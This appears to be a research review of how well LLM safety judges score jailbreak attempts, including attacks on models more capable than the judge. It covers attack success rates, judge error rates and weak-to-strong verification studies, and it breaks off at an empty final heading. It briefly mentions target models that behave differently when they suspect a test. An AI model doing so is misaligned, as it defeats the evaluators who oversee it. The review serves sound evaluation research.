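# Can safety judges reliably score models more capable than themselves?

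## What does a safety judge do, and when is its score valid?

A safety judge is a program, usually a language model, that reads another language model's output and labels or scores how harmful that output is. To test a model (the "target model"), researchers send it requests that it should refuse, often altered by an attack meant to get around its safety training (a "jailbreak"). The judge decides whether each attempt worked, and the share it counts as successes is the attack success rate. Researchers routinely cite this rate as evidence that one model is safer than another or that a defence works.

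People do this judging for small samples. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues hired five labellers, who rated 1,361 responses before the $2,500 budget ran out. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models handle safe and unsafe requests, covers more than 7.1 million prompt-response pairs, with about 14.3 million labels from two judge models. At the same price per response, human ratings for that audit would have cost about $13 million.

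Many of the judges in use are small, and some are old. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) used four models to judge harmful answers, each with 4 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The largest was a version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Whether such a judge can score a 2026 model depends on what the score has to measure.

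### Three kinds of judge

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, gave the procedure a standard form. For N test prompts x₁ … x_N that try to elicit a behaviour y,

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target's answer and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Whatever the rate conveys about harm enters through c.

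The HarmBench judge is a fine-tuned classifier, a model with extra training for this one task. Mazeika and colleagues started from Llama 2 13B and ran fifteen rounds of training. In each round, they used GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, to label a new batch of outputs, added every case on which the two models disagreed to the training pool, and retrained the judge. The finished judge agreed with human labels on 93.19% of a validation set of about 600 outputs.

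A general model can serve as a safety judge with just a prompt, without further training. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the response to a harmful request and returns a single word, SAFE or HARMFUL.

The remaining kind is a general model with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that the judge checks one by one. StrongREJECT, the instrument that Souly and colleagues built, asks the judge whether the target refused, and then how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

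score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal therefore scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

The judging procedure affects how often a judge agrees with human labels, even when the underlying model stays the same. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran several judging procedures on one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared their verdicts with human labels on 330 responses, none of them outright refusals. A prompt asking for a single overall verdict agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, and the StrongREJECT rubric agreed 93.0% of the time.

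### Recognising compliance and knowing whether the content works

A judge may need two abilities to score harm. The first is recognising compliance, which means that the target did what the request asked instead of refusing, changing the subject or producing nonsense. The second is knowing whether the content would work or cause harm, for instance whether the target's code would run.

HarmBench scores only compliance. An answer counts as compliance if the target model clearly tried, even if its code contains errors, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety measures from its capabilities. Souly and colleagues wanted the score to reflect both compliance and capability. They had found that the jailbreaks that most often got safety-trained models to answer also tended to make the answers worse, so a judge that only checks for refusals will overstate what an attacker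 gains.

The choice of scoring procedure can decide the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored a family of translation-based attacks on three models. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT criteria counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read a sample of 50 answers from one of the attacked models, 31 had only translated the request back into English. On another attack, the Qwen3 judge counted 37.3% of cases as successes and a fine-tuned classifier counted none, so the Qwen3 judge was not always the strictest.

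Of a judge's tasks, only checking whether content works obviously requires expertise. A refusal looks much the same in any subject, and a reader who knows no programming can still see that a page of code answers a request for code, but it takes a programmer to tell whether the code works. A working procedure and a broken one may differ in a single number, and tone and layout don't show which one works. A judge is therefore likely to have trouble checking content from a target that knows more than it does. Recognising compliance can also require expertise, since an answer can be so technical that a weak judge fails to see it as an answer.

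*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* offers some indirect support for the split. Three additional judges matched the main refusal judge on 94% to 95% of labels, but matched the main compliance judge on only 85% to 91%. The difference is at most suggestive, because the two comparisons used different sets of responses and checked judges against other judges.

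Rewording the question does not give a judge knowledge it lacks. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) asks its judge whether the response complies with the harmful request, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* asks whether the response "materially helps" the user carry it out. The second question is closer to what most people mean by harm. But a judge that cannot tell working code from broken code will presumably answer both questions based on whether the response looks helpful.

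StrongREJECT (Souly et al.) avoids this difficulty by including only requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The responses are therefore easy to check, but the close match between StrongREJECT's scores and human ratings is little evidence of how well it would score outputs that only a specialist could assess.

How much a judge must know is disputed. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) maintain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that a model's performance on a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task. They acknowledge the opposing argument that comparing answers is easier than producing them, so a model might judge work it could not do.

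### Reliability and validity

Chehbouni and colleagues take the word "validity" from measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with quantifying abstract concepts. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, so a reliable judge gives the same output the same score each time. A measurement is valid if the score reflects the concept being measured, which here is harm. Random errors in the scores indicate unreliability, and systematic errors indicate invalidity.

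Safety judges are not always reliable. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that they can be inconsistent across repeated runs of the same task. Averaging over several runs reduces this inconsistency, but not systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found judge models "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction", so repeating the scoring made the estimate more precise but no less biased.

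Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into a test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant property, and change its verdict when a small edit does. They prove that success on one half of the test puts no bound on success on the other. Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant edits 94.5% of the time but changed after relevant edits only 31.9% of the time. The judges were assessing whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, so these figures do not carry over to judgments of harm. For a safety judge, an equivalent relevant edit would turn a working procedure into a useless one, and a judge without the expertise to notice the change would still pass any test of consistency.

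Researchers usually validate a safety judge by measuring its agreement with human labels. Chehbouni and colleagues object that these labels may not be valid themselves, because studies define their criteria loosely and are often vague about the expertise annotators need. This objection is serious for safety because, if the labellers cannot tell whether a technical answer works, a judge can agree with them perfectly by repeating their mistakes.

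Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the true success criterion. They describe the criterion as an oracle and liken it to an expert's ruling on whether a response violates a stated policy. Claims about safety are about this criterion, but experiments usually observe only the judge's output.

### What an agreement figure can hide

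Suppose qualified people have labeled 10,000 outputs, and we treat their labels as correct, or "ground truth". Of these outputs, 500 are harmful. The judge catches 275 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 275 | 225 | 500 |
| Harmless | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |

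The judge is right on 9,300 of the 10,000 outputs (275 harmful and 9,025 harmless), so agreement is 93%. Its miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that it passes, is 225 out of 500, or 45%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, is 475 out of 9,500, or 5%. Only 275 of its 750 flags, or 37%, are right.

A judge that passed every output unread would have 95% agreement, more than the judge in the table. The judge in the table does better on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on harmful outputs and the accuracy on harmless ones. It scores 75%, while the judge that passes everything scores 50%, the same as chance.

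Real judges show the same pattern. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. Choosing the judge that agreed with the labels more often, 90% of the time rather than 85%, would have meant missing 43% of the violations rather than 24%.

Miss rates also vary a good deal between well-known judges. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four of them on 100 outputs, half of them harmful:

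| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% |

These rates were measured on one set of outputs and can change under distribution shift, when a judge scores outputs unlike those used to validate it. For example, HarmBench's miss rate rose to 36% on the same content in a different prose style.

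Many studies nevertheless report a single number for how well their judges perform. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports average agreement of about 94% on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language, but that average doesn't show whether the errors were misses or false alarms. *When Do Model Internals Help?* is much more useful to readers because it reports both error rates, measured against 624 labelled examples.

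With both rates in hand one can work out what the judge does to the headline figure. If x is the true share of harmful outputs, the measured share is on average

measured = (1 − miss rate) × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

For the judge in the worked example, this gives a measured share of 0.55 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 7.5%. The judge misses almost half of the harmful outputs but still overstates how common they are, because false alarms on the large harmless group outnumber the misses. At a true share of 10%, the two errors cancel and the measured share is correct. Above 10%, the judge understates the share of harmful outputs. It also shrinks differences between targets, measuring true shares of 5% and 15% as 7.5% and 12.5%.

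All this assumes that the error rates are the same for every target, but they can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two targets both produce harmful output half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's mix of misses and false alarms differs between the targets, so the measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a recurring safe behavior of the model Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

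Even a perfect judge's score is invalid if the target behaves differently when it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is designed to measure this risk.

### The question, stated precisely

The capability gap is how much better the target is than the judge at the subject of the output. It depends on the subject as well as the two models, so a judge may keep up with a target on harassment but fall far behind on network security. The question is how the miss rate and the false alarm rate change as this gap grows. A judge that cannot follow an answer might pass harmful content it doesn't recognise, or flag harmless technical text because it looks alarming, and agreement alone would not show which error had occurred.

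A judge that misses more of a more capable model's harmful output can make that model look safer than a weaker one that produces less. Suppose the judge from the worked example scores a more capable target that produces harmful output 10% of the time, twice as often as the weaker target. If the judge now misses 75% of that output and keeps its false alarm rate of 5%, the measured rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 7.0%, slightly below the weaker target's 7.5%.

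## Can a weaker model catch a stronger model's mistakes?

Using a small or old judge to score a newer target model assumes that a model can check work it could not have produced. The cleanest tests of this assumption use tasks with known answers, such as mathematics, because researchers can count the judge's errors without deciding what counts as harmful. In these tests, a miss is a wrong answer the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer it rejects.

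### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factorisation as an example of "verification asymmetry", the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If that holds widely, a judge does not need to be as capable as the model it scores.

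Checking can be easier than producing even within a single model. *VeriHarness* (2026), a method for checking work on long tasks, gives several reasons why a model can catch its own errors. Several attempts at the same task may disagree, and the checker can look where they do. It can also put all its effort into one claim, and look up a source or redo a calculation that the original attempts skipped. In the controlled experiments of *The Future of Facts* (2026), models also needed less exposure to a fact in training to judge statements about it than to produce it unprompted. With an amount of exposure between those two levels, a model can check a fact but not state it, and with less than that it can do neither.

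Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to safety in *HeteroGuard*. They describe safety judging as "substantially narrower in scope" than open-ended generation. They argue that a judge doesn't need the target's general ability and has to be reliable only about a few properties, such as harmfulness and whether the target refused. They built a panel of three weak judges on this principle, and the responses it flagged were up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as the average response.

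That result supports the argument less than it seems to, because a stronger model labeled which responses were harmful. Independent annotation matched those labels 99% of the time, but the reported kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.795. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 95% agreement, as happens when nearly all responses are harmless. Chen, Cai and colleagues present the panel as a way to sort responses by risk, not as a complete safeguard.

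The opposing argument is that a judge cannot recognise an error it would make itself. A judge can catch a wrong factorisation by multiplying the factors, however they were found, but many answers have no such simple check. To check a claim about how two drugs interact, a judge needs to know how they interact or be able to look it up, and a judge that shares the target's false belief will see nothing wrong. *VeriHarness* concedes that shared blind spots can persist when nobody examines the claim or when the available evidence cannot settle it.

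The two arguments are compatible because they describe different tasks. Whether a weaker model can catch a mistake in a given output depends on whether the output can be checked with less knowledge than it took to produce. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, is meant to provide such a check for tasks that lack one. How often such a check exists in practice is an empirical question.

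### Judges on questions they cannot answer

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared solving and judging on the same questions. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so style reveals little about which is correct. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got no credit if its verdicts contradicted each other.

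GPT-4o with a plain prompt chose the correct response for 50.9% of pairs. A prompt that made it write its own answer first raised this to 56.6%. The best judge was o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with 80.9%. Tan and colleagues then asked four of the models to answer the questions themselves:

| Model | Answers the question correctly | Picks the correct response |
|---|---|---|
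| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The columns are close, but the scores are not on the same scale because a judge chooses between two responses, while many of the questions offer up to ten options. A model much better at judging than at solving should therefore score clearly higher in the right-hand column, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro comes close to doing so.

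The results also differed by subject, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, all four models judged better than they solved, with Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring 37.5% at solving and 64.3% at judging. In coding, the pattern reversed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the correct program only 64.3% of the time. This matters for safety judging because some of the outputs are code, which the judge usually has to assess by reading.

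Special training can weaken the link between solving a problem and judging answers to it. A reward model (a model trained to give responses a numerical score) built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the untrained version. Some of that gain comes from the scoring method, because a reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect its verdict. Still, this small model judged GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that a specialised judge built from a weak model can assess a stronger one. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because they chose questions it was unsure of.

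Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reached a similar conclusion using human labels. They collected 1,200 model answers that people had marked for correctness, including answers to finance questions such as the differences between methods of reporting one company's stake in another. Judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves.

A correlation between solving and judging doesn't show how judges' accuracy changes as the target model improves, but JudgeBench offers a hint. Tan and colleagues generated a second set of 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better at these questions than the model they used for the first set. The best judge they tried on the second set scored only 53.9%.

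### How error detection falls as the target improves

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both targets and judges. The test set had 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning, all with known answers. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A model's success rate measured its ability, and the average success rate of all the models on a problem measured how hard that problem was. The judges then read eight of each target's responses to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. For each response, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict.

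The target's ability mainly affected how often judges accepted wrong answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every target had got wrong at least once, so the difference is not due to strong models failing on harder problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Judges did much better on correct answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest targets.

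Parameter count is a poor guide to the capability gap here. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it solved about 40% of one band of hard mathematics problems, while Qwen3-32B solved about 60%.

Miss rates that differ this much would distort any comparison between targets. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B gets 40% of its answers wrong and Qwen3-32B gets 20% wrong, and ignore false alarms. The judge would flag 0.68 × 40% = 27% of the first model's answers and 0.17 × 20% = 3.4% of the second's. The stronger model would appear to make an eighth as many errors, when it actually makes half as many.

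Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or stopping before they reach an answer, and a judge can notice these without being able to solve the problem. A strong model's errors are internally consistent. It may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the solution reads well throughout. In a sample drawn from 98,782 wrong answers, the share with surface errors fell steadily as the models being judged got stronger. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find the surface errors, and it may have the same weakness as the judges under study. If it overlooked more of these errors in polished answers, the decline would look steeper than it is.

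As problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. Their written reasoning suggests that this is because they tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the target's, and on hard problems their own solution is often wrong. When GPT-4o was the judge, its own solution was wrong in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems.

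On hard reasoning questions with three or four options, this habit pushed balanced accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance. A judge that settles on a wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. The result is direct evidence that judges miss errors they would make themselves.

Better solvers were better judges overall, as in JudgeBench, but how much better depended on the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own success rate (the correlation was above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, however capable the judge, and in the other two subjects it barely changed. On the easiest problems, some judges that could solve nearly all of them still differed by about ten percentage points in how well they judged. Knowing the answer helps, but it doesn't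 ensure that a judge will spot a subtle flaw in someone else's argument.

The choice of judge made little difference when the target model was strong. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers, and compared how much each raised the share of correct answers among those left. GPT-4o was usually the more useful filter for weaker targets, except on the easiest and hardest problems. For strong targets, neither judge caught many errors, and the share of correct answers rose by at most about ten percentage points with either.

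Most of these judges write only a short explanation before their verdict. Zhou and colleagues also tried two Qwen3 models that reason at length. These models also got worse at detecting errors as the targets got stronger, though less steeply.

### Expert-graded proofs from frontier models

The targets in *Variation in Verification* were not the strongest models of their time, and the problems had short final answers that a judge could compare with its own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder material, collecting 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiad sources. Most of the problems call for a proof, and the solutions came from three frontier models of 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A team of 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded all 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took 90 minutes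 on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong.

Pandit and colleagues then gave the same steps to 29 models. The table shows a selection, with their figures converted into miss and false alarm rates:

| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 86.5% |
| o3 | 38% | 5% | 78.7% |
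| gpt-oss-20B | 43% | 7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% | 54.3% |

All the judges have low false alarm rates, so the miss rate separates the good ones from the bad. The two weakest judges in the table pass nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B agrees with the experts on about 61% of steps, but a judge that passed every step would agree on 58%.

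The grading rules somewhat inflate the miss rates. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong even if the step itself is sound, so a judge that overlooks one error can be marked down for several misses. Scoring whole solutions removes this effect, because a judge needs to find only one faulty step to reject a flawed solution. Under this scoring, GPT-4.1 still passed 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 6% for GPT-5.

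In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but established it for only a single input. The human graders rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance that judged fairly well on this test, accepted it without mentioning the gap. Zhou and colleagues describe this sort of error, in which no part of the text contradicts another. The target's strength also mattered. All three frontier models, when used as judges, caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest target, more easily than those of the other two targets.

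The table also includes encouraging results for anyone who must use a weaker judge. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B is far less capable than GPT-5, but it caught 57% of the wrong steps and did much better than the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Its reasoning seems to account for a good part of this performance. When Pandit and colleagues limited gpt-oss-20B to brief reasoning, its score on a measure that combines both kinds of accuracy fell from 70.9 to 59.7. A majority vote over as many as 16 brief attempts did not make up the difference.

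Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. They had each frontier model grade its own solutions, and found that the share of steps it graded correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier than solving. A model that passed every step would be right about only the steps it had written correctly, so its two shares would be equal. A model therefore only has to grade better than that to look better at checking than at solving. Each model was also grading itself, so the test involved no capability gap between the judge and the model being judged.

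### Judges trained on older models' answers

Fine-tuned classifiers such as the HarmBench judge may also fall behind because newer targets write answers unlike those the classifiers were trained on. The HarmBench judge's training examples came from models that existed by early 2024.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this ageing with nine models, which they split into a weak and a strong group by how many problems they solved in DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weak group, mostly older models, solved 17% to 26%, and the strong group solved 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one whichever order they were shown in. They trained three base models as judges with three methods each, which gave nine set-ups.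 The methods were imitating good verdicts, learning from contrasts between good and bad verdicts, and a mixture of the two.

In all nine set-ups, judges trained on the weak models' answers were less accurate on the strong models' answers than on the weak models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Both groups of models answered the same questions, so harder questions cannot explain the difference.

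These losses are smaller than the 51-point fall in error detection that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B, but the two tasks differ. A judge that must choose between two answers, one of which is wrong, cannot accept both. Judges that see one answer at a time, as safety judges normally do, most often fail by accepting everything.

The loss could mean that the training data was outdated, or that strong models' answers are harder for any judge. Retraining judges from the start on strong models' answers helps to tell these apart. The retrained judges did better on such answers in every set-up, by 0.3 to 7.6 points over judges with older training data. Outdated data was clearly part of the problem, but fresh data did not always solve it. Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.5 points when trained on contrasting verdicts and gained 7.0 from retraining, but when trained by imitation it lost 4.1 points and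 gained only 0.3.

Updating an existing judge worked nearly as well as training a new one for two of the three base models. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weak models' answers and trained them for one more round on strong models' answers. The gap between the judges' accuracy on the two groups shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one base model, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the third. The extra round did little harm to the judges' accuracy on older models' answers, which changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

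How quickly the judges became outdated depended on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, they lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from retraining. New questions often reduced accuracy more than new target models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons on the mathematics data, the judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

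### Do the findings hold for 2026 models?

Models have improved a lot since these experiments. Few people would now choose the judges described above for a hard task, and the targets in *Hard2Verify* are no longer frontier models. But judges might still miss more mistakes as the target's capability advantage grows, since this relationship has already held across several changes of scale. Zhou and colleagues found it among models with a few billion parameters and again when they added one with 235 billion, and the results of Pandit and colleagues fit it at the 2025 frontier.

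No published study appears to have repeated the 15-by-15 design with models released in 2026. *The Future of Facts* comes closest to testing one part of the explanation, that errors close to the truth are harder to catch. It asked two recent models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, to reject false statements about the positions of songs in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart. Both models rejected near misses less often than random errors, and the difference was greatest for the nearest misses. But the experiment did not vary which model made the error, and chart positions are very different from proofs.

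*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of wrong answers that pass automatic checks, adds little evidence on this question. Its two main targets came from frontier laboratories but ranked only about 16th and 17th on a coding index at the time. The paper says that its data provide no evidence either way about stronger models, and that the differences it found cannot be attributed to the target's capability. It is therefore unclear whether the newest judges have kept pace with the newest targets. They may have, if reasoning ability improves checking as much as it improves solving.

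### From wrong answers to harmful ones

These experiments measure how well judges assess correctness, which is only part of assessing harm, and how far the results carry over depends on the kind of harm. Sometimes the mistake itself is harmful, as when a target gives wrong medical advice or writes code with a security hole. A judge that misses the mistake then also misses the harm, so the miss rates from mathematics are a reasonable warning of what to expect.

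In most jailbreak tests, the target has tried to answer a harmful request, and the answer is dangerous if it is correct. A judge that has to decide whether the content works, and that accepts almost anything a strong model writes, will count broken instructions as harmful. Accepting a wrong answer is therefore a false alarm in these tests, whereas it was a miss in the mathematics tests. Judges would miss harm when they reject correct answers because their own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that this happens more on hard problems but less with strong targets. If their results carry over, a weak judge would overstate the danger of a strong model's technical answers more often than understate it.

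That inference assumes that the judge recognises dangerous content. In the correctness tests, the prompt states the problem and tells the judge to look for errors. A safety judge may have to notice the danger without such a cue, and none of these experiments tests that ability.

The argument of Chen, Cai and colleagues is most plausible for recognising compliance, which usually takes no expertise. The poor results on olympiad proofs give little reason to distrust a judge that only recognises compliance. They are more relevant to scores meant to measure how useful an answer would be to someone trying to cause harm.

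## How accurate are safety judges outside the data they were validated on?

A judge that scores only compliance can fail when outputs differ from those used to validate it, even though recognising compliance takes little expertise. The fine-tuned HarmBench judge agreed with human labels on 93% of its own validation set. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Coin Flip for Safety* on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to undisguised harmful requests, and it was right 45% of the time. The two samples were assembled very differently, which explains some of the gap, but other studies also find that judges are less accurate on unfamiliar data.

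### How a good validation score can mislead

Validation shows how often a judge's verdicts match human labels on one sample, but not what those verdicts depend on. *Safer or Luckier?* gives the example of a labelled set in which most of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge could reach high agreement on that set by looking for apologies, and nobody could tell from the agreement figure. The shortcut fails when a target refuses without apologising, or apologises and then answers anyway.

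*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, reports a severe drop in a trained safety classifier's score, from 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data to 0.448 on the competition's test set. The entrants blame the validation step, because picking the classifier that scores best on familiar data favours features that work only on that data. Their replacement only checks whether the request is harmful and whether the answer contains a refusal. It came third with a score of 0.66. Such a rule works fairly well on new data, but once it has judged a request harmful, it counts any answer without a recognised refusal as harmful, including nonsense.

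Schwinn and colleagues describe three ways a safety test can differ from a judge's validation data. An attack can distort the target model's output, so even a harmful answer reads oddly. A new target model writes in its own style. The requests may also be harder to judge, as when the test involves requests for subtle propaganda but the validation data contained mostly explicit violence.

Validation sets are usually too small to cover many combinations of attack, target model and category of harm. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) chose its judge by comparing six candidates on 200 jailbreak prompts and responses. If those 200 had been spread evenly over five attacks, four targets and seven categories of harm, each combination would have had one or two examples.

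The definition of harm can change too. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested this with a deliberately absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges followed the policy, but Llama Guard and Nemotron, both dedicated safety judges, did significantly worse than the rest, probably because safety training had given them a fixed definition of unsafe. A dedicated judge may therefore apply the policy it was trained on to a benchmark that uses a different one.

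### Near-chance accuracy in A Coin Flip for Safety

Schwinn and colleagues ran the largest human check of these problems. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and tried them on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods, ranging from asking directly to automated attacks that search for a prompt that works. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Because the ratings measure compliance, an answer could count as harmful even if its content wouldn't work.

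The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves. Hired annotators, who first had to pass a short quiz, rated the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful.

The main test used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for every pairing of target model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges tested were the HarmBench classifier, LLaMA Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions. Accuracy also varied between pairings in ways that would be hard to predict. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

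A judge that outputs a score can fail because its cut-off for "harmful" is too high or too low, which would be easy to fix. Schwinn and colleagues tested for this by measuring AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it accurate.

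### What the selected answers can show

These results cover only answers that the fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful, because Schwinn and colleagues used it to filter all the outputs before labelling. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 answers per request, and nearly all of them are refusals or irrelevant, so labelling everything would have used up the budget on easy cases.

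Keeping only flagged outputs removes the cases that are easy to judge and leaves in the first judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 outputs, passes 9,000 that are all harmless, and flags 1,000, of which 220 are harmful. A second judge that gave the same verdicts would be right on 9,220 of the 10,000, or 92%. On a sample of the flagged outputs that was half harmful and half harmless, it would call everything harmful and be right half the time. The same judge can therefore have an agreement rate above 90% on the full set and 50% accuracy on the balanced sample.

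The 220 in this example is close to what the study found. Schwinn and colleagues report 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which means that only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts.)

"Coin flip" is therefore a fair description of how judges handled the disputed outputs, but too harsh for how they handle outputs overall. The disputed outputs matter a great deal because an attack success rate is calculated from the number of outputs the judge flags. If most flags are wrong, being right about thousands of refusals does little to make that rate accurate.

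Because of the filter, *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cannot measure how much harm judges miss overall. Humans never reviewed the harmful answers that StrongREJECT judged safe, so the study provides strong evidence of false alarms but almost none about StrongREJECT's misses.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its GPT-4o-mini judge by having people label 100 responses that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed. The labels agreed with the judge 93% of the time, but 13 of the 14 errors were harmful responses that the judge had passed, which is the opposite of the error Schwinn and colleagues found. Those 13 responses are 13% of the passed group, and in most safety tests the passed group is by far the larger one. If the same rates held in a test where the judge flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, it would catch 99 harmful responses and miss 117. The actual figures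 would depend on the model being tested, since the sample deliberately included models without safety training.

### Corrected attack success rates

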